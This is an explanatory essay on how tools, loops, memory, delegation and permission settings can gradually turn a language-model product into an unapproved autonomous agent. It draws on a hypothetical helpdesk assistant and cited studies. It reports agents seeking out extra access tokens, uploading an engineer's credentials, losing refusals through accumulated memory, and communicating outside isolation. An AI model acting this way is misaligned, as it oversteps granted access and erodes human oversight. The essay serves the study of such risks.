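# Detecting when added software turns an AI system into an autonomous agent

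## The parts of a language-model system and the question of gradual change

A large language model is a trained network that turns input text into output text. By itself, it cannot look up an order, send an email or recall yesterday's conversation. Companies that sell chat assistants, coding tools or customer-service products therefore add ordinary software that supplies the model's input, stores its output and carries out actions. With enough of this software, the system becomes what the industry calls an AI agent, roughly one that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses those steps as it goes.

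Developers seldom add all of that software at once. They add a search function in one release and a notes file in another, and somebody reviews each addition as it comes. A product can become a different kind of system this way, even though no single release seemed to make it one.

### One call to a model

*Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial from Educated Guesswork, starts with a chatbot of a few lines of code. The user types that their shirt is blue, then asks what colour it is. The model answers that it has no way of knowing. The model is stateless, meaning that each call starts only from the text sent with it, and the program had sent only the latest message. The tutorial then changes the program to keep a list of everything both sides have written and send the whole list with every call. The chatbot now answers correctly, with the same model as before.

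When a conversation outgrows the input a model can take, many products run separate code that replaces the older part with a summary. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) built such a mechanism, set it to run after a single message, and then questioned the model about it. The model answered that no replacement had happened and described the summary, which was in its input, as a briefing that comes with the start of a session. After Waites added a line of data giving the number of replacements so far, the model answered correctly. This is one demonstration and gives no error rate, but the reason for the result is general. A model receives information about the surrounding software only through text which that software supplies. A reviewer who wants to know what a product can do therefore has to examine the software, not just question the chatbot.

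### What the surrounding software adds

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, uses "scaffolding" to mean code around a language model that augments its capabilities, excluding changes to the model's internals, such as further training. Many engineers call the same thing a "harness". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes the harness, which runs the cycle of actions, from the scaffold, which supplies tools and other modules. AISafety.info's definition of scaffolding covers both.

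A **tool** is a function that the model can request and the scaffolding can run. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the developer sends the model a description of each function. The model's output may then contain a structured request with the function's name and arguments. The developer's code, not the model, runs the function and returns the result to the model as further input. Educated Guesswork illustrates this with a thermometer function that isn't connected to a thermometer and always returns 25, so the chatbot reports a temperature of 25 degrees. Adding another tool to that program, one that turns on the heating, requires a new entry in a single file and no change to the code that runs the tools.

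A **loop** is scaffolding that calls the model repeatedly, giving it the result of each action, until a stopping condition is met. Anthropic's version is one "while" statement. As long as the output contains a tool request, the code runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This small amount of code makes the number and order of actions depend on the model's output, instead of a sequence written by a programmer. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of a customer-service agent that fetches a ticket, looks up the account, drafts a reply, checks it against a policy and sends it. Another run on the same task may take a different path. The loop can also run outside the developer's own code. Anthropic's servers run it for web search and a few other tools, so one request from an application can trigger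 several searches before an answer is returned.

**Memory** is information that the scaffolding stores outside the model and feeds back in later steps or sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* implements it as a directory of files on the developer's own storage. In the worked example, the model handles a customer-service ticket. It first asks to list the directory, which holds a file of service guidelines and another on refund policies, before writing a draft. A developer enables the feature by adding one entry to the request and writing code to handle the file operations. Anthropic's interface then inserts an instruction telling the model to view the directory before doing anything else.

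**Delegation** means that one model-driven process hands a task to another. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the process that receives the task is called a subagent. It has its own instructions, tools and permissions, and it returns only its result. Users can no longer follow the work as a single thread of actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) treats this problem as unsolved.

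### A system as model, scaffolding and environment

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a safety test for agents that do office work, write the whole arrangement as

S = (M, H, E)

where M is the model, H the scaffolding (the letter stands for harness) and E the environment, that is, the files, databases, mailboxes or websites on which actions operate. The scaffolding fixes which observations can reach the model and which actions the model can request. It also holds the permissions, the memory and the logs.

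In a simple example, a system's environment is a database of support tickets, and its only tool sets a ticket's status. At step *t* the database is in state *s<sub>t</sub>*, with ticket 4127 open. The scaffolding builds an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* from that state and the history so far. The observation contains the ticket's text, the customer's last message saying that everything works now, and the tool's description. The model turns *o<sub>t</sub>* into output, which here includes an action request *a<sub>t</sub>* to set ticket 4127 to "closed". The request alone does not change the database. The scaffolding parses it and checks it against its rules, and may return an error instead of running the function. If it runs the function, the database moves to state *s<sub>t+1</sub>*, with the ticket closed, and the next observation includes the result.

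A person may start this pass, approve *a<sub>t</sub>* before it takes effect, or read the outcome. Agency and autonomy therefore need separate words. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by choosing its own steps and acting on the world; autonomy is the degree to which it acts without a person deciding or approving each step. A system that works out twenty steps but waits for a person to approve each one has a good deal of agency and little autonomy. A script that emails birthday greetings every morning has little agency but a good deal of autonomy.

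Both are properties of S. Bisconti and colleagues observe that a model without write access cannot damage a file, though the same model could with a full command line. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes this separation furthest by proposing a system in which the model only predicts, and explicit, audited scaffolding code (or a human process) supplies any agency. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents from real deployments by whether a person took part in each contribution the system made or the system proceeded alone between points of human involvement. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved systems proceeding alone. Of the 152 failures that went unnoticed until they affected later actions or other people, 114 came from systems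 where a person took part in each contribution, typically as a wrong answer that looked right. These counts are not failure rates, because incident collections depend on what gets reported, and nobody ran the same model under two different set-ups for comparison. The counts support the view that the set-up shapes the form a failure takes, but they do not establish that more autonomy means more failures.

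M and H are harder to separate than the formula suggests. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) attributes this to developers now training models together with particular harnesses. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, Claude has been optimised in training on the exact formats of its memory and command-line tools, so it calls them more reliably than home-made equivalents. A short addition to the scaffolding can therefore add more ability than its length suggests. Reid and colleagues add that scaffolding is necessary for a competent agent but not sufficient, since much of the recent progress comes from training models to plan and to use tools. Replacing the model therefore also changes S, even if the scaffolding stays the same.

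Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, complain that "more agentic" lumps together a stronger model, richer scaffolding, a longer-lived task and access to a more consequential environment, none of which implies the others. They also add a fourth term to the formula, S = (M, H, E, U), where U is the user or institution that delegates authority. This term is useful for thinking about approval because the first three can all change while the authority U granted is still based on an older version of the system. The approved baseline is that older version, with the tools, permissions and purpose that a named person or body last reviewed and approved.

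### Can small approved changes add up to an unapproved agent?

The question is whether a series of small, separately reasonable additions can produce an agent that nobody approved as such. *Shadow Agents* (Pan, 2026), a software engineer's essay, describes two ways this could happen, though neither is a documented incident. In the first, a program that sorts support tickets gains a model call that summarises them, then one that suggests a category. A later change applies the category automatically when confidence is high, and another credits the customer for known billing errors under fifty dollars. Each step is a one-line change to a service that has already passed review, and reviewers look for faults in the lines in front of them. In the second, a supplier adds an "assistant" feature to software the company already uses, and an administrator ticks a box to enable it. These examples make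 the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it occurs.

A series of safe changes leaves a system safe only if each reviewer judged the change against the system as it stood that day, and if the grounds for every earlier approval are still true. The argument that the label "agent" adds nothing because each change was safe depends on both conditions. For example, a reviewer may allow access to customer records because an employee reads each result. If a later change removes the employee, the system still has access to the records, but the reason for allowing it no longer applies.

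Tests by the model's developer will not necessarily catch this either. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing before release does not account for the tools that users and deployers connect afterwards, or for how they structure calls to the model. The paper also treats agency as a matter of degree, whereas Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it has a loop. The point at which a series of changes turns a system into an agent therefore depends on the criterion used.

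Three situations are easy to confuse here, and they call for different kinds of detection.

Some systems are agents **by design**. AutoGPT, which Chan and colleagues use as their example, takes a high-level goal and has the model repeatedly produce reasoning, a plan, criticism of the plan and an action. Anthropic describes a product that transcribes, categorises and submits receipts for travel expenses. If the company's system rejects a hotel bill, the product may stop to ask whether to fetch the expense policy. The people who review such a product know that it is an agent, whether or not they review it well.

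Pan's ticket sorter is an **unreviewed sum**. Every part did what its author intended, and somebody accepted every part, but nobody made a decision about the whole system. Each change left a trace in the code or the settings, so a reviewer can in principle find the unreviewed sum by examining the changes together.

**Unintended behaviour** leaves no such trace, because no change was made to produce it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes experiments on one form of it. An agent first completes a harmless scripted task, such as a file clean-up, that encourages a habit suited to that task. The researchers carry the resulting memory into a fresh session with a different job, such as changing a payment, and compare the agent's behaviour with and without the memory. They count the cases in which the agent takes an irreversible action without consulting the user or making a check that would have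 exposed the mistake. They conclude that memory of benign interactions can lead to such actions, which nobody means to allow when they approve a notes file.

The broader claims about unintended agency are more theoretical. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that interactions among a system's parts can make it highly goal-directed even when each part is much simpler, but it draws mostly on analogies from psychology, biology and neighbouring fields. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI deliberately trained to be non-agentic and includes a section on how agency might still emerge in it. The paper treats that outcome as unlikely and calls for more research. Memory carried into the wrong task is currently the better-supported concern. Detecting it requires testing or observing the running system, because the list of changes would show only a notes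 file.

### The helpdesk assistant

In a hypothetical example of gradual change, a company gives its support staff an assistant that summarises tickets. Over the following months, the product team makes eight changes, each for a sensible reason.

| Change | What the assistant does from then on | The team's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release 0 | Summarises tickets for staff, who start every run and read every result | Long tickets take time to read |
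| 1 | Searches the help articles | Summaries can point to the right article |
| 2 | Reads customer accounts | Staff copy order details in by hand |
| 3 | Keeps a notes file between sessions | Staff retype the same corrections |
| 4 | Makes repeated tool calls, at most ten, until it judges the ticket resolved | A single search often misses |
| 5 | Sends replies after a staff click | Staff paste drafts into the mail program |
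| 6 | Sends replies that it classes as routine without a click | Staff click these through unread |
| 7 | Starts a run whenever a ticket arrives; a weekly sample check replaces the remaining clicks | Tickets wait overnight |
| 8 | Hands subtasks to a second assistant that can pay refunds | The refunds team already uses that assistant |

The model stays the same throughout. Changes 1, 2, 5 and 8 extend what the system can read or do, while 3 and 4 let it carry information forward and keep going. Changes 6 and 7 remove people from the process without adding any tools, so a reviewer who looks only for new capabilities could miss both.

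Suppose a customer writes at two in the morning that the company has charged her twice for a subscription. Under release 0, the ticket waits until an employee opens it and asks the assistant for a summary. The employee does everything else: finding the account, confirming the double charge, asking the refunds team for the money and writing back. After change 8, the ticket's arrival starts the run. The scaffolding loads the notes file, the model calls tools to retrieve the account and a help article on duplicate charges, and the helpdesk assistant passes the refund to the second assistant as a subtask. The customer gets her refund and an apology before any employee is awake, and an employee may see the case on Friday if it is in the sample. Yet the helpdesk assistant still has no payment tool of its own; its tool list contains search, account lookup, notes, replies and a way to pass on a task.

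## How memory, tools, loops and delegation combine into agency

The helpdesk assistant could refund a customer while the staff slept only because the eight changes to it interact. Each change on its own leaves a good deal for a person to do, and a reviewer who looks at it in isolation has good reason to approve it.

### What each addition does by itself

Search and account lookup (changes 1 and 2) give the assistant more information to use in its summaries. An employee still decides whether to run the assistant, reads the summary and does whatever the ticket requires. Account lookup adds the risk that a summary could include private details that don't belong in it, but an employee sees the summary before anyone outside the company does.

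A tool that sends mail differs from both, since nobody can unsend a reply. Under change 5, an employee decides whether to send each reply, so the assistant can draft replies but can't send them on its own. Zhu and Cai grade delegated authority from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions with approval, to directly changing the outside world, and they treat it as independent of the model's capability. Change 6 gives the assistant the highest of these levels for routine replies, without altering the mail tool.

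The notes file (change 3) lets one session affect the next, to a degree that depends on what the model writes there. Zhu and Cai warn that "persistence" can refer to several things that are not interchangeable: the context of a conversation, memory of past episodes, a task record that allows work to resume, a learned skill, and lasting authority. The team wanted the file for corrections, such as the right name for a product, but it can also hold "waiting for the warehouse on ticket 4127, try again tomorrow", which is a task record, or "the supervisor says small refunds are fine", which a later session may treat as standing authority. The file still has no effect until somebody starts a session.

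With the loop (change 4), the result of one tool call influences the choice of the next. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a specified state, runs unattended but executes a policy, because a developer decided in advance how it responds to each deviation. A language model in a loop generates its own course of action from the goal and what it observes, within its tools and permissions. After change 4, staff still start every run and read the outcome, and every tool in the loop is read-only except the notes file.

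Change 7 removes the person who decides that there is something to do. In Foster's account, a conventional software service waits for a client to call it, whereas an agent decides when to act. The helpdesk assistant now falls between the two, because the ticket's arrival starts the run. That alone would not make it an agent, since plenty of old software, such as a nightly backup, starts without anyone asking.

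Delegation (change 8) lets the assistant use another system's tools. If staff still started and read every run, this would be like sending a form to another department. The refunds assistant might also ask an employee to confirm each payment, but that depends on the refunds team's settings, which the helpdesk team may never have seen.

Foster makes the general point that ingredients like these have long existed in separate kinds of software. Long-running services persist, background programs act without prompting, planning software pursues objectives, and distributed systems operate in open environments. What is new is a single general-purpose system that does all four.

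### How the additions interact

A system has memory if it can write something and later read it back, whatever its developers call the function. Suppose the company had rejected the notes file, but a later release let the assistant add internal comments to tickets. If the assistant commented on an unfinished enquiry, any later run that opened the ticket would read that comment as input. In the notation S = (M, H, E), this memory is in the environment E, not the scaffolding H, so a reviewer who searches only the scaffolding will not find it.

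Memory also weakens the limit on the loop. The team capped each run at ten tool calls, but if a run stops at the tenth call and the notes record where it stopped, the next run can carry on. The assistant can therefore make up to 10*n* calls on one task over *n* runs. Before change 7, an employee had to start each run and would probably have noticed the fifth one about the same parcel. Starting runs automatically removes that unintended check.

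A system can start itself most directly through a scheduling tool. For example, the model requests a run for nine the next morning, and the scaffolding creates it. The helpdesk assistant has no such tool, but changes 6 and 7 together come close to supplying one, because the assistant's own messages can lead to new runs. When the assistant sends a customer a question and the customer answers, the ticket software files the answer as a new ticket, which starts a run. A customer's automatic out-of-office reply would have the same effect, and two automatic mail systems could keep replying to each other for some time.

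Delegation changes what the helpdesk assistant can cause without changing its own permissions. If the refunds assistant accepts any well-formed request, the helpdesk assistant can in effect cause any action open to either of them. If the refunds assistant can also delegate tasks, the range of actions grows again. The refunds assistant makes each payment under its own credentials, so the payment system records a permitted caller.

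In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, a column on trust in agentic systems, Alglave (2026) describes the danger as permissions that widen silently across handoffs. For systems meant to stay bounded, Alglave proposes limits that carry over from one handoff to the next, and a rule that a component given a task may not call new tools or start coordinating others. A strict version of such a limit lets the recipient do, on the sender's behalf, only what both may do, P<sub>A</sub> ∩ P<sub>B</sub>. The refund would then fail, since the helpdesk assistant has no permission to pay. The team could still get its feature, but somebody would have to grant the helpdesk assistant the right to make refunds, and a reviewer could see that decision. Zhu and Cai conclude that open protocols for passing tasks between agents help systems work together but do not establish that the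 delegation is trustworthy.

The definition of agency in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a paper from early 2025, helps explain why convenient additions have this effect. A system has "functional agency" to the degree that it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat does only the first. The paper rates a language model low on the second because the model holds correlations between prompts and responses but does not represent what an intervention would do. A loop feeds the results of real interventions back to the model, and a notes file keeps them after the session ends. Ordinary scaffolding therefore seems to raise a system on the same scale where the model alone scores poorly, though the paper does not measure this.

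### The dispute over tool AI

Long before language models could call functions, researchers argued over whether useful tools turn into agents. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended the idea of "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The relevant passage, which a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses the example of Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

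Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes the argument at greater length before attacking it. Karnofsky describes software as a calculation followed by a use of the result. The calculation finds the action A that scores highest on some parameter P, given the data D:

A<sub>best</sub> = argmax<sub>A</sub> P(A, D)

In Karnofsky's account, a tool displays the action it calculates to be best, with an explanation, while an agent executes that action. He holds that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software. They could therefore build an extremely capable AI and leave it in tool mode, where he sees no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

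Tool mode is possible because calculating an answer can be separated from acting on it, but that separation also makes tool mode easy to leave. Change 6 crosses Karnofsky's distinction with a single edit, replacing "show the draft" with "send the draft" while the calculation stays the same. The scheme also assumes that the calculation ends before anything happens, an assumption that a loop can break. By the time the assistant presents an answer under change 4, it may have run ten lookups and rewritten its notes. Those acts are mild, but approving the final step does not cover them. Branwen also passes on the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's objection that the summary shown to the user may omit the most important drawback or put the proposal in the best possible light.

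Branwen accepts that people can build tools and argues that they will not stick to them. Part of the case is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person's part takes a share *h* of the time, and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the process as a whole speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

which can never exceed 1/*h*. When the person takes half the time, no improvement in the software can more than double the speed. A helpdesk ticket that needs two minutes of computing and waits ten hours for a click has an *h* above 99%, so faster software gains almost nothing and removing the click gains almost everything.

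The person's contribution may also decline in quality. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

This fits the helpdesk team's reasons for changes 6 and 7, which were that people clicked approve without reading and tickets waited overnight. But it is only a pressure toward agents, and Branwen allows that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the move. A company that loses more from wrong refunds than from slow ones has an economic reason to keep human approval.

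Branwen also makes the more ambitious claim that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. Choosing what to look up, how long to compute and which data to collect are all actions, so a system that can choose them should reach better answers. The essay offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so can do whatever a tool can do. The proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

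Branwen's argument also compares performance without considering the harm from mistakes. Many of Branwen's examples are actions only in a loose sense. Attention mechanisms, for example, let a neural network give more weight to parts of its input but change nothing outside the network. The argument explains why a product team wants search and a loop, which improve the assistant's answers, but it gives no reason to let the assistant send mail unattended.

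Language models gained much of their ability by predicting existing text, without acting on anything, which suggests that a tool can be very capable. But Branwen notes that GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents well after training only on prediction.

Two shorter essays offer other explanations for the push towards agency. *Tools want to become agents* considers a planning tool that must make the best use of its owner's resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be one in which it acts. If a manager asked the helpdesk assistant how to clear the backlog, it might well recommend change 6. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that models become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that the companies want this because their users do. If so, replacing the model could bring a product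 closer to agency even if its tools and permissions stayed the same.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejects the assumption that broad usefulness requires a general agent. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, in which agents are one kind of product among others. A self-driving car with a conversational interface has separate components for vision, planning and speech, which together cover more than any one does alone. A system made of goal-directed parts need not have a common purpose or maximise anything as a whole. Drexler adds that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

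That last claim is a stronger reply to Branwen than it may seem, because speed matters a great deal when handling the thousandth duplicate charge but hardly at all when setting the refund policy. A company could automate the handling of duplicate charges and keep control of the policy. But many small decisions can amount to a policy. An assistant that grants every borderline claim has made the company's refund terms more generous in practice, even if the written terms haven't changed.

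Drexler's argument about composition is similarly limited, because it shows only that bounded services *need not* add up to an agent. Search, lookup and mail are bounded services, but a loop that keeps calling them until the ticket is resolved uses them all for one goal, and the notes and the automatic start keep it going. Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between agents and non-agents and that coupled services may develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler calls for further study of the conditions for avoiding this.

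In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" meant to keep agency out of the model itself. It uses explicit theories about the world to estimate P(Y | X), the probability that Y is the right answer to question X, and it keeps no state between questions. In their view, dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). The design leaves out goals and restricts the affordances to giving probabilities.

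They also describe how a user could turn this predictor into an agent, "intentionally or inadvertently", without modifying it. A program outside the model

1. asks what an agent pursuing goal G would do next, given the observations o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>;
2. executes the answer;
3. records the result as o<sub>t+1</sub> and asks again.

The predictor still has no goal and no memory. The wording of the question supplies the goal, the growing list of observations serves as the memory, and the outside program carries out the actions. This is the agent version of Karnofsky's second step, run in a loop. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that its model is not an agent, but a reviewer learns very little from that about a product built on the model. A careless person can even replace part of the program, as when an employee approves every draft without reading it and so carries out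 step 2 by hand. Bengio and colleagues note that a system which only answers questions still affects the world through the users who act on its answers.

As a defence, they propose that the predictor also estimate the probability of harm from each question or answer, and that the system withhold any answer above a set threshold. They do not think technical measures are enough without law and regulation. The filter might well stop a request for help with a weapon, but it would allow a small refund and the next hundred like it, because it estimates the harm from each exchange separately and does not check whether the exchanges together make the system an agent.

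### Behaviour that no component was meant to produce

Experiments have tested a narrower question, whether the ordinary accumulation of memory, tools and procedures changes behaviour in ways that nobody chose. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that modify themselves as they work. They write an agent's changeable parts as θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow) and each update as

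θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*)

where τ is the record of a finished task and *r* the feedback on it. The helpdesk team changes the same parts by hand, over months and with a review each time.

In one memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without the strategies in its input. With the strategies, its refusals fell by nearly half, although the model had not changed and the strategies came from ordinary programming work. The main comparison is between some memory and none, so we can't tell whether the content of the strategies caused the drop or whether other added text would have had a similar effect.

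In another experiment, similar to the helpdesk example, researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. Without the history, none of the seven models tested acted unsafely. With it, in more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose actions that had scored well before but went against the interests of the user or the company. In a medical case, the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the rate measures how easily such a history misleads a model, not how often such histories arise in practice.

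The researchers also let a record build up by itself over 100 simulated conversations between a service agent and its users, and checked the agent on ten test requests after every tenth conversation. Its behaviour stayed stable until conversation 60, then deteriorated abruptly. The logs showed that between conversations 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. The test was small and used only one model. Still, anyone who examined the agent at conversation 50 would have found nothing wrong, and its tools and permissions were the same ten conversations later. By contrast, safety declined gradually when the researchers had models retrain themselves.

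For tools, the team gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and invited the agent to write a reusable tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second called for the same tool where security mattered, for example to unpack an archive with a file path crafted to escape the folder. On average, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This includes 34.5% in which the tool was vulnerable and 31% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. In the latter cases, inspecting the tool's code would have found no fault. The experiment didn't test agents that wrote new code for the second task, so the figures don't isolate the effect of reuse.

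Agents were even worse at judging whether external tools were safe. The researchers hid malicious code in eight popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When explicitly told to assess safety first, that model refused 69% of the time.

The workflow experiment comes closest to showing harmless parts combining into a harmful system. An automatic optimiser spent 20 rounds improving how a system solved programming exercises. The resulting workflow generated three answers and combined them through a selection step. That step tended to pick detailed answers, and when the request was for malicious software, the more detailed answer was often the more harmful one. In one case it picked a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

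Shao and colleagues tried two simple fixes: instructing agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, and adding an instruction to consider safety during the selection step.

| What the agent gained | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies from past programming work | Refuses to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| A record of past cases and ratings | Acts against the user's or company's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
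| An optimised workflow | Refuses to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The instructions helped in every case but never fully restored the original behaviour. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may produce different rates.

Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion, including the experiments in *The Memory Trap* on habits carried over from harmless jobs. Alglave summarises a two-week deployment by Shapira and colleagues, who saw agents obey people who were not their owners, disclose sensitive information, consume resources without control and spread unsafe practices to one another. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had begun communicating with one another.

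All of these systems were agents from the start, however. The studies show that added parts and shared surroundings can change what an agent does, but not that they can turn a tool into an agent. Shao and colleagues measured a loss of safety, which is different from a gain in agency. A coding agent may refuse fewer harmful requests and still take no more steps without approval than before.

### Evidence of unnoticed crossings

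There is little direct evidence of a series of changes turning a system into an agent, by some stated criterion, without anyone noticing at the time. No published account appears to describe a product that began as a tool, became an agent through separately approved changes, and was recognised as one only afterwards.

Most documented conversions were deliberate. Branwen mentions YouTube's recommendation system, which switched from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own choices. The US drone programme comes somewhat closer to an unplanned conversion. According to Branwen, the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that operational pressure was reducing human control to a formality. If so, humans were losing control because of workload, without anyone deciding to give it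 up. But Branwen gives only indications of this, without a dated series of changes.

Incident collections do not fill the gap. The 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues sorted show how much a person was involved when something went wrong, but not which earlier releases had reduced that person's role. To establish that added software had turned a system into an agent, an investigator would need the system's dated versions, the approval given to each, and one criterion to apply to them all. Companies hold such records but have little reason to publish them, and a company that never noticed the change would not know it had anything to publish. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such changes are rare, though it is no evidence that they are common.

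The mechanisms are not in much doubt. An engineer can confirm on a test system that ticket comments work as memory, or that a handoff lets one system use another's permissions. The experiments also support the claim that accumulated memory can change an agent's behaviour, at least for the models tested, in mostly simulated settings. Organisations may approve such additions one by one and lose track of the total, but this is an inference from the mechanisms, the economic pressure Branwen describes and the habit of reviewing each change separately. Nobody has published a measurement of how often it happens.

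## How permissions widen without a decision

All eight changes to the helpdesk assistant were releases, so somebody had a chance to review them. A system can also gain autonomy between releases, without any change to the team's own code, when a user saves a setting, an administrator gives an account new rights, or a supplier changes a default.

Under change 5, staff click to send each reply. Suppose the mail program has a tick box, "don't ask again for replies like this", and an employee ticks it for delivery updates. If the program saves that choice for the whole team, the assistant now sends the team's delivery updates unattended. Part of change 6 has then happened without a release or the product team's knowledge.

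The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Code. It was designed as an agent, so the evidence is about an agent gaining autonomy rather than a tool becoming one.

### Saved rules, skipped prompts and inherited credentials

In its Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer's operating system. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent tries to run a project's tests, and the prompt includes an option to stop asking about that command. Choosing it saves an allow-rule in a settings file, usually at the root of the project's repository, and the rule applies to every later session in that repository. Choosing it for a chain of commands can save up to five rules at once. Permission to modify files, by contrast, lapses when the session ends.

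An impatient user who only wants to get past one interruption can create a standing permission with a single keypress. Removing it later requires somebody to remember that it exists.

Some users skip permission prompts. Claude Code has a bypass mode that turns off nearly all of them, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

Credentials determine how much an approved command can do. A command that the scaffolding runs on an engineer's computer normally inherits the engineer's environment variables, which may include keys to cloud services. In March 2026, Anthropic added an optional setting that strips Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials from such commands, which implies that the commands otherwise receive them. If the engineer joins the on-call rota and gets keys to the production database, the agent on that computer may get them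 at the same time, although nobody decided to give it access.

Agents do use access they happen to find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from March 2026, describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes its logged incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user would have approved.

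The helpdesk assistant could gain access in the same way. Suppose it reads customer accounts through a service account that it shares with another program, and its lookup tool passes free-form queries to the database. If the finance team expands the service account's permissions so that the other program can issue credits, the assistant's lookup tool can also write to the database, even though reviewers approved it for reading.

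### How a rule for one program can permit almost any command

Many Claude Code users have a permission rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, where Bash is the shell and Python is a programming language. When the model requests a command, the scaffolding compares its text with the rule, which requires only that the command start with "python". The rest can be a complete program that deletes files, uploads data or starts any other command, so the rule doesn't limit the command's effects.

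Some permission rules allow more than they appear to. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule allowing every command of git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, also allows an option that makes git run a program the caller chooses. A rule allowing `devbox run`, which executes a command inside a prepared development environment, would also allow `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command to delete the current directory. The rule `Bash(git log *)` is much narrower because its fixed words limit it to displaying the project's history.

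Claude Code closes some of these gaps. It splits chained commands and checks each part, so permission for one command doesn't extend to another joined to it. But matching the text of a command can't determine what a Python script will do when it runs.

Narrow permissions can also add up to a general one. A developer may let a coding agent edit project files without asking and, on another day, let it run the project's tests. Each permission is sensible by itself, and neither explicitly allows the agent to run Python. But because tests are code that the agent can write, the two permissions together let it run almost any code by putting it in a test.

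### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The 97% figure can't establish this by itself, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an attentive reviewer would approve those too. The 39% figure shows that users do refuse things, but they have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, since a plan can be unwelcome without being dangerous.

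By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand in their settings files. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. If all three figures are shares of the same users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had in practice given general permission. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Many users had therefore largely stopped approving each step before Anthropic changed any default.

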